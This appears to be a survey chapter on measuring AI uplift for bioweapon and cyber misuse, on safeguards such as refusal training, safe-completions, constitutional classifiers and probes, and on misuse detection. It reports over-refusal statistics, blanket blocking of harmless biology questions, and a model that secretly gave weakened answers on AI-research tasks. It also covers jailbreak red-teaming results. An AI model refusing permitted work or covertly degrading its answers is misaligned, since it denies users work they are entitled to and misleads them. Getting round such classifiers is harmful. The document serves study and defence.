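The research organization RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. Experts rated how workable the plans were, and the ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.64), as Gupta and colleagues recount. If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64 percent of the time. But 15 teams were too few to reliably detect a moderate effect. The participants also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the results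 reflect the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge.

OpenAI tested how access to GPT-4 affected the answers of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and let the experts use a research version that refused fewer requests. On a 10-point scale, experts with access scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. Students with access scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant. The larger gains for experts fit Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that new information helps people most if they have the skill to use it, but they may also have come from the experts' less restricted model.

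In 2025 the Virology Capabilities Test compared models with specialists. It contains difficult questions about problems in virology laboratories, some with images. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it identifies every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resources except language models and colleagues. On average, they answered 22 percent of the questions in their own specialties correctly. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of them.

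The test shows that a model can answer questions that specialists find hard, but not whether a novice would know what to ask. In 2025, Anthropic had novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Gupta and colleagues, plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those written without it. Anthropic's trials of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants. In an earlier trial with a previous Claude model, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

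### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The research group Active Site tested whether people could do the laboratory work in addition to writing about it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. From June to August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modeled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

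Seventy-seven participants could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

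Only four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models greatly reducing people's success or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent of participants would succeed without a model and 40 percent with one. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial could still provide evidence against the most dramatic predictions. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12 percent to succeed without a model and 27 percent with one, so they overestimated both the novices' ability and the models' help.

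People with models did somewhat better on parts of the work. Of those with models, 69 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

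The trial changed some forecasts of biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters agreed much more closely after learning the results and seeing each other's estimates. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently thought laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles.

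### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), also published in February 2026, found a much larger effect using models from the same generation. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some sets. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts without models on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

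The two studies used many of the same models, so their results must differ mainly because of the tasks and the participants. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions in Zhang's study, alternating between using models and working without them. Another 47, who could program, did the longer computing tasks. Some had experience in testing or prompting language models, which an ordinary novice would lack.

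Models working alone often did better than novices using them. The novices sometimes failed to get a model's best answer or to recognize it. Written tests of a model usually avoid this problem, because experts write precise questions and the model answers them directly. A novice in a laboratory may not notice that an answer is wrong or know which follow-up question to ask. In the Active Site trial, using models more did not predict success at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one model.

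Many researchers attributed the trial's result to tacit knowledge, practical skill learned from experience that is hard to put into words. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause by reading the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with models as choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

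Of those 29, possibly the only people with a realistic chance, 41 percent succeeded, compared with 21 percent of the original 56. The models had often recommended the wrong materials, a mistake unrelated to participants' practical skill. Models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes. It is unknown whether the other participants would have succeeded with better advice, since those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the reanalysis weakens the claim that only a lack of practical skill held people back.

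*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defense against misuse, because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic skills. Automation might also replace some of the skill, though only for people with access to a laboratory robot. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model wrote instructions that such a robot used to carry out a standard procedure successfully.

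The number of steps makes a large difference too. A written test gives credit for each correct answer, but an experiment may fail if any one step does. If a person completes each step with probability q, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of completing k steps is

qᵏ

Suppose a procedure has 10 steps. A novice who gets each step right 70 percent of the time would complete it about 3 percent of the time. If a model raises the success rate for each step to 80 percent, the novice would complete the procedure 11 percent of the time, which is still low. At 95 percent per step, the novice would complete it 60 percent of the time. Steady improvement in a model's advice could therefore have little visible effect on the final result at first and a large effect later.

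### Later trials with trained biologists

A trial of novices is weak evidence of how much models help people with laboratory experience. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, users with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates in April 2026, before releasing Claude Mythos Preview to selected users. It gave them 16 working hours to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

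| Who wrote the plan | Number | Average number of fatal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six with only the internet, but none of them wrote a complete plan, and the best plan contained two fatal errors. People with Opus 4.6 appear to have done worse than those with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because people in the earlier trial could spread their work over four days instead of three. With about 10 people in each group, the difference may also be due to chance. Anthropic cautions that even a perfect written plan would be hard to carry out.

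In Amazon's trial, published in July, plans written with its model sometimes received ratings typical of expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a substantial improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. A model can therefore give expert-level answers without greatly improving a novice's plan, if the novice could find enough of the same information elsewhere.

In September, biology experts who tried to plan an attack with Claude Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. None considered it equal to a world-leading specialist. They complained that it presented guesses as facts and made errors that only a knowledgeable user would notice. The model scored 58 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22 percent for experts.

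Anthropic also tested a beneficial use. Five biologists, each working with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams from the others. The best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model.

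Of Anthropic's tests, this exercise comes closest to measuring a model's benefits with the methods used for its harms. It suggests that a model can help biologists work outside their specialty, which would be useful for both defense and attack. But no team worked without the model, so the exercise cannot show how much of the success was due to the model.

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity tests come closer to the real task than biology tests do, because a model can carry out the whole attack on a computer. A tester can give the model a program with a known flaw and check whether it finds the flaw or gains control of the program, so no expert has to judge whether a written plan would work.

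Epoch AI's results for GLM-5.3 showed that models improved quickly at such tests in 2026. In Anthropic's own tests, published in September, Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all reported tasks, including finding and exploiting flaws.

These tests mostly measure what a model can do alone. Unlike uplift studies, they do not show how much more damage a criminal would do with the model than with existing tools. Tests of a single program also leave out the staff at a real company who might notice an intrusion and respond.

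Anthropic makes some of this ability available to defenders. All users of Claude Fable 5.1, the more restricted public version of Mythos 5.1, can use it to search source code for flaws. Anthropic also sells a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs. The company is more cautious about other potentially dangerous requests, and its System Card acknowledges that the safeguards still block some harmless work.

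Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on timing as well as skill. If attackers need 30 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, a hospital that needs 14 days to install the repair is safe. If a model shortens the attackers' work to one day, the hospital is exposed for 13 days, even if the same model found the flaw and wrote the repair. Faster discovery helps defenders only if they can also test and install repairs quickly, and capability tests do not measure how long that takes.

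### How quickly results date

Developers released four leading models while the Active Site trial was running. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and describe models from mid-2025. They still provide a baseline for novices' skill, but they cannot show that newer models are safe. A finding that a model does help people do harm stays valid longer, because later models are unlikely to lose a dangerous ability unless their developers remove it or add safeguards.

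Tests also become less informative as models improve. Once a model beats most experts on written questions, a higher score provides little evidence of whether it would help a novice. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, noted that the newest automated test of whether the model could replace rare biological experts dated from May 2026, more than three months before the model's release.

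The evaluation group METR (2026), where one of the Active Site trial's senior authors works, suggests running large laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster written tests. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $400,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test. But METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, because four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. Smaller laboratory studies may be inconclusive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study that tested OpenAI's o1, had too few participants to produce a significant result.

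METR's schedule assumes that a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a danger, so it does not suit open-weight models.

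## Blocking harmful help while answering legitimate requests, 2022 to 2026

If tests show that a hosted model could help people do harm, its developer can still release it with safeguards, though these also hinder honest users somewhat.

In August 2026, GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, published *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of the available methods by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues. The survey covers measures at three levels. Developers can change the model by filtering its training data or through later training. They can control its deployment by monitoring use and limiting access. They also test models before release, which helps them decide on safeguards and release conditions.

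Four layers of protection may apply to a request sent to a hosted model. Most of the drawbacks listed below come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a summary by an association of leading AI developers.

| Layer | What it works from | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | The conversation so far | The model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
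| Training to give a safe partial answer | The conversation and the level of detail in the answer | Specialists may not get the details they need |
| Classifiers | Requests and replies, checked by separate programs | Some harmless requests fail, and replies may take longer |
| Action against accounts | One user's activity over time | Users lose some privacy, and unusual research may look suspicious |

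The Forum recommends combining safeguards that fail in different ways. For example, three layers might each miss 10 percent of harmful requests and wrongly stop 1 percent of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, 0.1 percent of harmful requests get through all three, but together they stop about 3 percent of harmless requests. If all three miss the same harmful requests, 10 percent still get through, and the extra layers mostly stop more harmless ones.

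### Training a model to refuse

Learning to predict text does not specifically teach a model to decline requests. Developers usually teach this in two stages. They first fine-tune the model on examples of good behavior, including polite refusals of dangerous requests. Then they have people compare pairs of replies, and use those preferences as a reward signal to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. Some developers now have another AI model do much of the comparing, guided by written principles. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to decline some requests by the time it launched in November 2022.

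Refusal training reduces harmful answers considerably. According to Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, OpenAI cut rule-breaking responses by 82 percent in GPT-4. OpenAI had spent six months on safety work before releasing the model, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. The Frontier Model Forum explains that refusal training changes how a model behaves without removing its underlying abilities.

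The training also makes models refuse some legitimate requests, which researchers call over-refusal. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest to measure this. It contains 250 safe prompts that a model should answer, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model that reacts mainly to alarming words will do badly on these. The test also contains 200 similar but unsafe prompts, and a model that answers everything will do badly on those.

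XSTest is a small, handwritten test, and a developer could easily train a model to pass it. In 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues published OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, which they made by having language models rewrite harmful prompts. They found that models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too.

Anthropic runs a similar pair of tests on its own models, with harmful and harmless prompts in 16 subject areas and seven languages. In June 2026, it published the following results for three models, first through its API and then on its website, claude.ai, where it gives them additional standing instructions.

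| Model | Safe replies to harmful prompts: API | Safe replies: website | Refusals of harmless prompts: API | Refusals: website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 98.29% | 0.40% | 0.91% |

Fable 5's results show the trade-off within a single model. On the website, its rate of unsafe replies fell from 3.06 to 1.49 percent, but its rate of refusing harmless prompts rose from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. Anthropic chose these prompts for their sensitive subjects, so ordinary users would probably see fewer such refusals.

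A model can have a low over-refusal score even when its safeguards heavily restrict what users can get from it. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers on, at a time when they sent most biology questions to a weaker model. Answers from the weaker model presumably did not count as refusals, so the test did not measure how much the diversion hindered biologists.

### Giving a safe partial answer

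Refusal training can also fail by making a model's response depend too much on how a request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework charge from a distance, one of which sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 refused that one and answered the other in full, because it had learned to judge what the user seemed to intend.

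Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge the safety of its answer rather than of the request. When asked for the figures for a firework circuit, GPT-5 declined to give them, but it named the relevant safety standards, advised working under a licensed specialist, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

The method, called safe-completions, has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt and the relevant safety policy, and the model writes a reply. Another model discards unsafe replies. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples without showing it the policy, so it must learn to recall the rules. The examples teach it to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that explains the reason and suggests an alternative.

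In the second stage, the model practices on many prompts, and other models score each answer for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

An answer scores high on helpfulness if it does what the user wanted or offers a useful alternative. For example, full instructions for something dangerous might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe general explanation might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to explain what it safely can.

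Under this formula, an answer that breaks the policy can still earn a higher reward than a fully safe one. If the violation is slight, the answer might score 0.7 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the fully safe explanation. The result depends largely on how severely the scoring model penalizes borderline answers.

OpenAI also changed the policy itself, which had required models to refuse anything that resembled advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, for example by giving detailed steps or solving a technical problem. A model may describe car thieves' common methods in general terms but may not provide a guide. If a user states a harmful intent, such as a plan to blow up a building, the model should still decline to help, even with general information.

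To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which also differed in many other ways. They used about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from real ChatGPT conversations and generated four answers to each. A reasoning model classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious, and graded the answers.

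In the controlled comparison, safe-completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. The remaining mistakes were less severe, and the model was more helpful. The comparison of o3 and GPT-5 gave similar results. Because the controlled comparison changed only the safety training, it is good evidence that the method caused the improvement.

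The helpfulness result needs more care because Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness only over answers graded safe, so the averages for two models may cover different prompts. If the older model answered a difficult question dangerously and the newer one answered it safely, only the newer model's answer counts toward its average. OpenAI also wrote the policy, trained the models to follow it and used a model to judge whether they had. An outside expert might draw the line between general and dangerous information differently.

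For honest users, a partial answer is usually better than a refusal. Such an answer helps a student who wants to understand how fireworks work, but it does little for a licensed technician who needs the exact figures. Under this method, even an excellent reason for asking makes little difference unless OpenAI can verify it.

Later researchers kept looking for alternatives to a bare refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts the model while it is writing so that its refusals contain more explanation and constructive suggestions, but does not change which requests the model refuses. This would make refusals less frustrating but would not give users more access to dual-use information.

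### Classifiers that check requests and replies

A developer can also use separate programs to check a model's inputs and outputs. Their main advantage is that the developer can retrain them in weeks without changing the model. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 was an early example, though customers had to install it themselves.

In early 2025 Anthropic introduced constitutional classifiers. Their "constitution" is a list of rules describing which content to allow, such as ordinary chemistry, and which to block, such as help with chemical weapons. A language model uses the rules to write many examples of allowed and blocked content, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples. To change what the classifiers block, Anthropic edits the rules and repeats the process.

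The first system had one classifier for requests and another for replies. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The classifiers reduced the jailbreaks' success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also reports a test on 5,000 real conversations with ordinary users, in which the system increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model.

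Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to reduce both drawbacks. They first replaced the request classifier with one that assesses the reply together with the request, because the meaning of a reply may depend on the request. Human testers looked for a method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions and produced at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model.

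Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the old system in 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the new one in 226,000. The rate fell by about half, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. With so few successes, the drop could be luck, since testers would have found two or fewer about one time in five even if the new system were no better than the old one. A cheaper version of the new system had 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But the questions and the rewards for testers had changed between the tests of the old and new systems.

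The new classifier cost about 50 percent more to run than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had a small classifier check everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the large one costs c₂, and a share p of exchanges go on to the large one, the average cost is

c₁ + p × c₂

The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, and it passed about 10 percent of exchanges on to the large one. The average cost was therefore about 43 percent of the cost of running the large classifier on everything. The small classifier can err on the side of flagging exchanges, because its false alarms only lead to a second check.

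They reduced the cost further with a probe, which uses calculations that the model has already made while writing its reply. At each token, the probe multiplies the model's internal values, a, by learned weights, w, adds a constant, b, and converts the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over several consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd word would not cause a whole reply to be flagged. The probe needs almost no extra computation, and it makes different mistakes from the separate classifiers, so the two work better together.

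The final system checks every exchange with a probe, then examines the flagged ones with a combination of a probe and a classifier. This takes less than a fortieth of the computation needed to run the large classifier on every exchange. When Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges. The false positive rate could be slightly lower, since some of those exchanges may have been harmful. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that produced detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert testers had found such methods for the previous version, with considerable effort.

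### Why a small false positive rate blocks so many people

As with text detectors, even a very accurate classifier will block far more honest users than attackers if attackers are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95 percent of those 100. The table treats the rates measured for Anthropic's two systems as pure false positive rates.

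| False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 95 | 400 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 95 | about 53 |

Anderljung and Hazell's misuse-use trade-off can show whether this is worthwhile. Let q be the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the classifier detects, f the false positive rate, B the harm that blocking a harmful request prevents on average, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. The classifier passes their test when

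B / C > f × (1 − q) / (d × q)

At the higher false positive rate, the right-hand side is 400, so the benefit of stopping a harmful request must be at least 400 times the loss to a wrongly blocked user. If each wrongful block wastes five minutes, legitimate users lose about 33 hours for every harmful request stopped. That is far too much time to lose to prevent one spam email. But if each harmful request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that kills 1,000 people, stopping it prevents an average of 0.1 deaths, which most people would consider worth 33 hours.

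These numbers are invented, and B is especially hard to estimate. B should include only the marginal risk, not harm the attacker could have done anyway. The same error rate may therefore be acceptable for blocking weapons questions but not for blocking spam.

The average also doesn't show which users are affected most. If 1 percent of requests concern biology and all the false positives fall on them, an overall rate of 0.05 percent means the classifier wrongly blocks 5 percent of biology requests. A biologist who asks 20 questions a day would expect to be blocked about once a day, while a historian might never notice the classifier.

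### Action against accounts

Attackers who fail can try again, and a classifier that evaluates each exchange separately ignores their earlier attempts. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer can reduce this risk by looking at an account's whole history. Clifford describes how a user who repeatedly triggers a filter may receive a warning, then lose some access and eventually lose the account.

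Account histories also help developers tell honest users from attackers. One blocked question about a toxin is little evidence of misuse. Fifty in an evening may justify reviewing the account, although a toxicologist might ask that many too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers may find it hard to define abusive patterns without flagging legitimate research.

This layer somewhat reduces privacy for all users, including those whom no filter ever blocks. Anthropic requires businesses that use its most capable models to let it keep their requests and the replies for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train models on the data. Clifford points out that developers can study general patterns of misuse without having employees read individual conversations, but deciding whether to close an account may require someone to read them.

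### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden limits on AI research

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few approved partners, while the public received Claude Fable 5, which had extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Other classifiers looked for attempts to train a competing model on Fable's answers. On Anthropic's website and in its apps, a flagged request went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. The API refused flagged requests by default and returned a reason.

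In Anthropic's own tests, the new classifiers greatly reduced how much an attacker could do with the model. An automated attacker completed 5 percent of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 73 percent with Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers were not perfectly robust, and the UK AI Security Institute obtained some prohibited answers within hours.

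Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI, at first without telling users when it did so. According to the original description, quoted in Willison (2026), the model would give less effective help with tasks such as building the systems used to train large models, without switching to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

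That small share of all requests could still be a large share of the requests from the people concerned. If those organizations produced 0.1 percent of the traffic, the limits would affect about 30 percent of their requests. That percentage would be lower if they used Claude more than most customers, which seems likely for companies and laboratories that build AI.

Anthropic's stated reason was that Claude might speed up other developers building equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. The company's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical limits would also stop those most willing to break the terms. These limits go beyond preventing misuse in the usual sense, because a researcher who designs a better training system may not intend any harm.

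*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued that the policy strengthened the view that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Brundage and colleagues had worried in 2018 that companies might do this. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, thought the limits would hinder people developing AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research.

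Jeremy Howard, who had weighed the arguments over GPT-2 in 2019, objected instead that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while denying others the same help. He therefore expected AI to keep advancing and Anthropic to gain power over everyone else.

The secrecy was the easiest part to criticize, because a researcher who is refused can use another model, while one who receives a secretly weakened answer may build on it. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, had described secretly slowing or degrading a suspected attacker's answers as an experimental safeguard, and had warned that it could seriously mislead legitimate users if developers misapplied it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the visible filters as frustrating but consistent and mainly criticized the hidden limits.

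Anthropic reversed the policy almost immediately. A spokesperson apologized, telling Goldman that "we made the wrong tradeoff." By June 11 Anthropic had changed its published description, and it now visibly sent requests about advanced AI development to an Opus model, as it did with other flagged requests. It warned that users might experience more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The change addressed the complaint about secrecy, but the limits and Howard's objection remained.

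### Loosening the limits on biology

The biology filter affected a much wider group of users. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including those about symptoms and laboratory results. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

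Anthropic had expected many false positives. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests had shown the model could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. In one exercise on protecting crops, two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed all three teams that included specialists. Harmful and beneficial biology can also look alike, since scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it.

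The earlier constitutional classifiers blocked a narrow range of weapons questions, which helps explain why they flagged so little ordinary traffic. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened the blocked range to include many questions that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Under these rules, a classifier that was good at recognizing biology would block a student's homework questions. Better training alone could not fix this, so Anthropic had to change which questions the classifier was meant to block.

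Anthropic argued that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. This is a reasonable defense of a temporary filter. A programmer got a better model sooner, and a biology student who used the website still got an answer from Opus 4.8, which was already available. Most people rarely noticed the filters, since Anthropic's early data showed no diversion to Opus in more than 95 percent of sessions. However, that average is again weak evidence of how often the filters affected people who work in biology.

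Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained it. On August 7 it announced that the new version had diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests in testing. Anthropic found that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement gives no detection rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how much protection, if any, was lost.

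Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so the people who could benefit most from Fable 5's knowledge of biology were still the most likely to be blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that this meant Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and planned to serve professionals in those fields through vetted access.

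According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic said in September that some users would see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. A developer loses customers when it blocks too much, but much of the harm from blocking too little falls on people who never used the model.

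## Misuse found in deployed models, 2022 to 2026

Filters and refusals miss some harmful requests, so the developer of a hosted model also searches its records for people who have misused the model. OpenAI described such cases in 2022 and has published regular reports on them since 2024. Anthropic now publishes similar reports. Readers can compare the reported misuse with the predictions made in 2019, although each company chooses which cases to describe.

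### How developers search their own traffic

An investigation may begin when a classifier flags a conversation, when many accounts behave alike, or when someone outside the company sends a tip. Investigators read the suspicious conversations, look for related accounts and try to identify the people behind them. If they confirm misuse, the company closes the accounts and adjusts its automatic detection to recognize similar activity. It may also alert victims, other companies or governments.

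Coordinated misuse is hard to notice because nobody can read millions of messages a day, and each conversation may look harmless on its own. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find such patterns without having staff read every conversation:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation, for example by stating what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
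2. A program converts each summary into a list of numbers, chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm groups similar summaries into clusters.
4. A language model gives each cluster a title and description, and the system arranges the clusters from broad subjects to narrow ones.

Clio identified the right category 94 percent of the time on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects the researchers knew, compared with 5 percent for guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

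One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts belonged to a spam network and removed them. Through Clio, Anthropic also found people reselling access to Claude. Before the 2024 US elections, the company used Clio to look for political misuse. Most of what it removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit even for honest candidates.

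Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers. A language model rated how worrying each conversation was, and the researchers looked for clusters where its ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. They had flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison can reveal likely mistakes, but it assumes the language model's ratings are correct.

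Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Because it looks for patterns across many conversations, it is also unlikely to find a single person who asks one very dangerous question, and much more likely to notice a spammer with 500 accounts.

Tips from outside a company can reveal misuse that it cannot see in its own data. OpenAI told Anthropic about people in Kenya who had returned to its services after a ban, and Anthropic then found an account producing fake grassroots political posts in batches of 50. Another tip, from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary organization Wagner, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

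Unlike the forum monitoring of 2019, these methods can reveal misuse by people who never discuss it in public, sometimes before a campaign begins. But developers usually can't track the text once a user copies it elsewhere, so they have to rely on social networks and outside researchers to learn whether anyone read it.

### Google's study of reported incidents

In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google and its AI company DeepMind collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, covering images, sound and video as well as text. They classified each case by the tactics people used and their apparent goal.

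| Goal | Share |
|---|---|
| Influencing public opinion | 27% |
| Making money from products or content | 21% |
| Fraud | 18% |
| Demonstrating a weakness for research | 15% |
| Harassment | 6% |
| Reaching a larger audience | 4% |
| Cyberattacks | 1% |

The shares count tactics, so a case that combined fake accounts with faked images counts more than once. The remaining goals were rare or unclear.

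Most cases of misuse required little technical skill. People mainly used widely available tools to impersonate someone, invent online personas or fabricate evidence. In one fraud, criminals imitated an employee's colleagues on a video call and obtained $25 million. Text accounted for about 30 percent of the recorded links between a tactic and a medium, a smaller share than the debate over GPT-2 might suggest. Impersonation relied mostly on sound and video.

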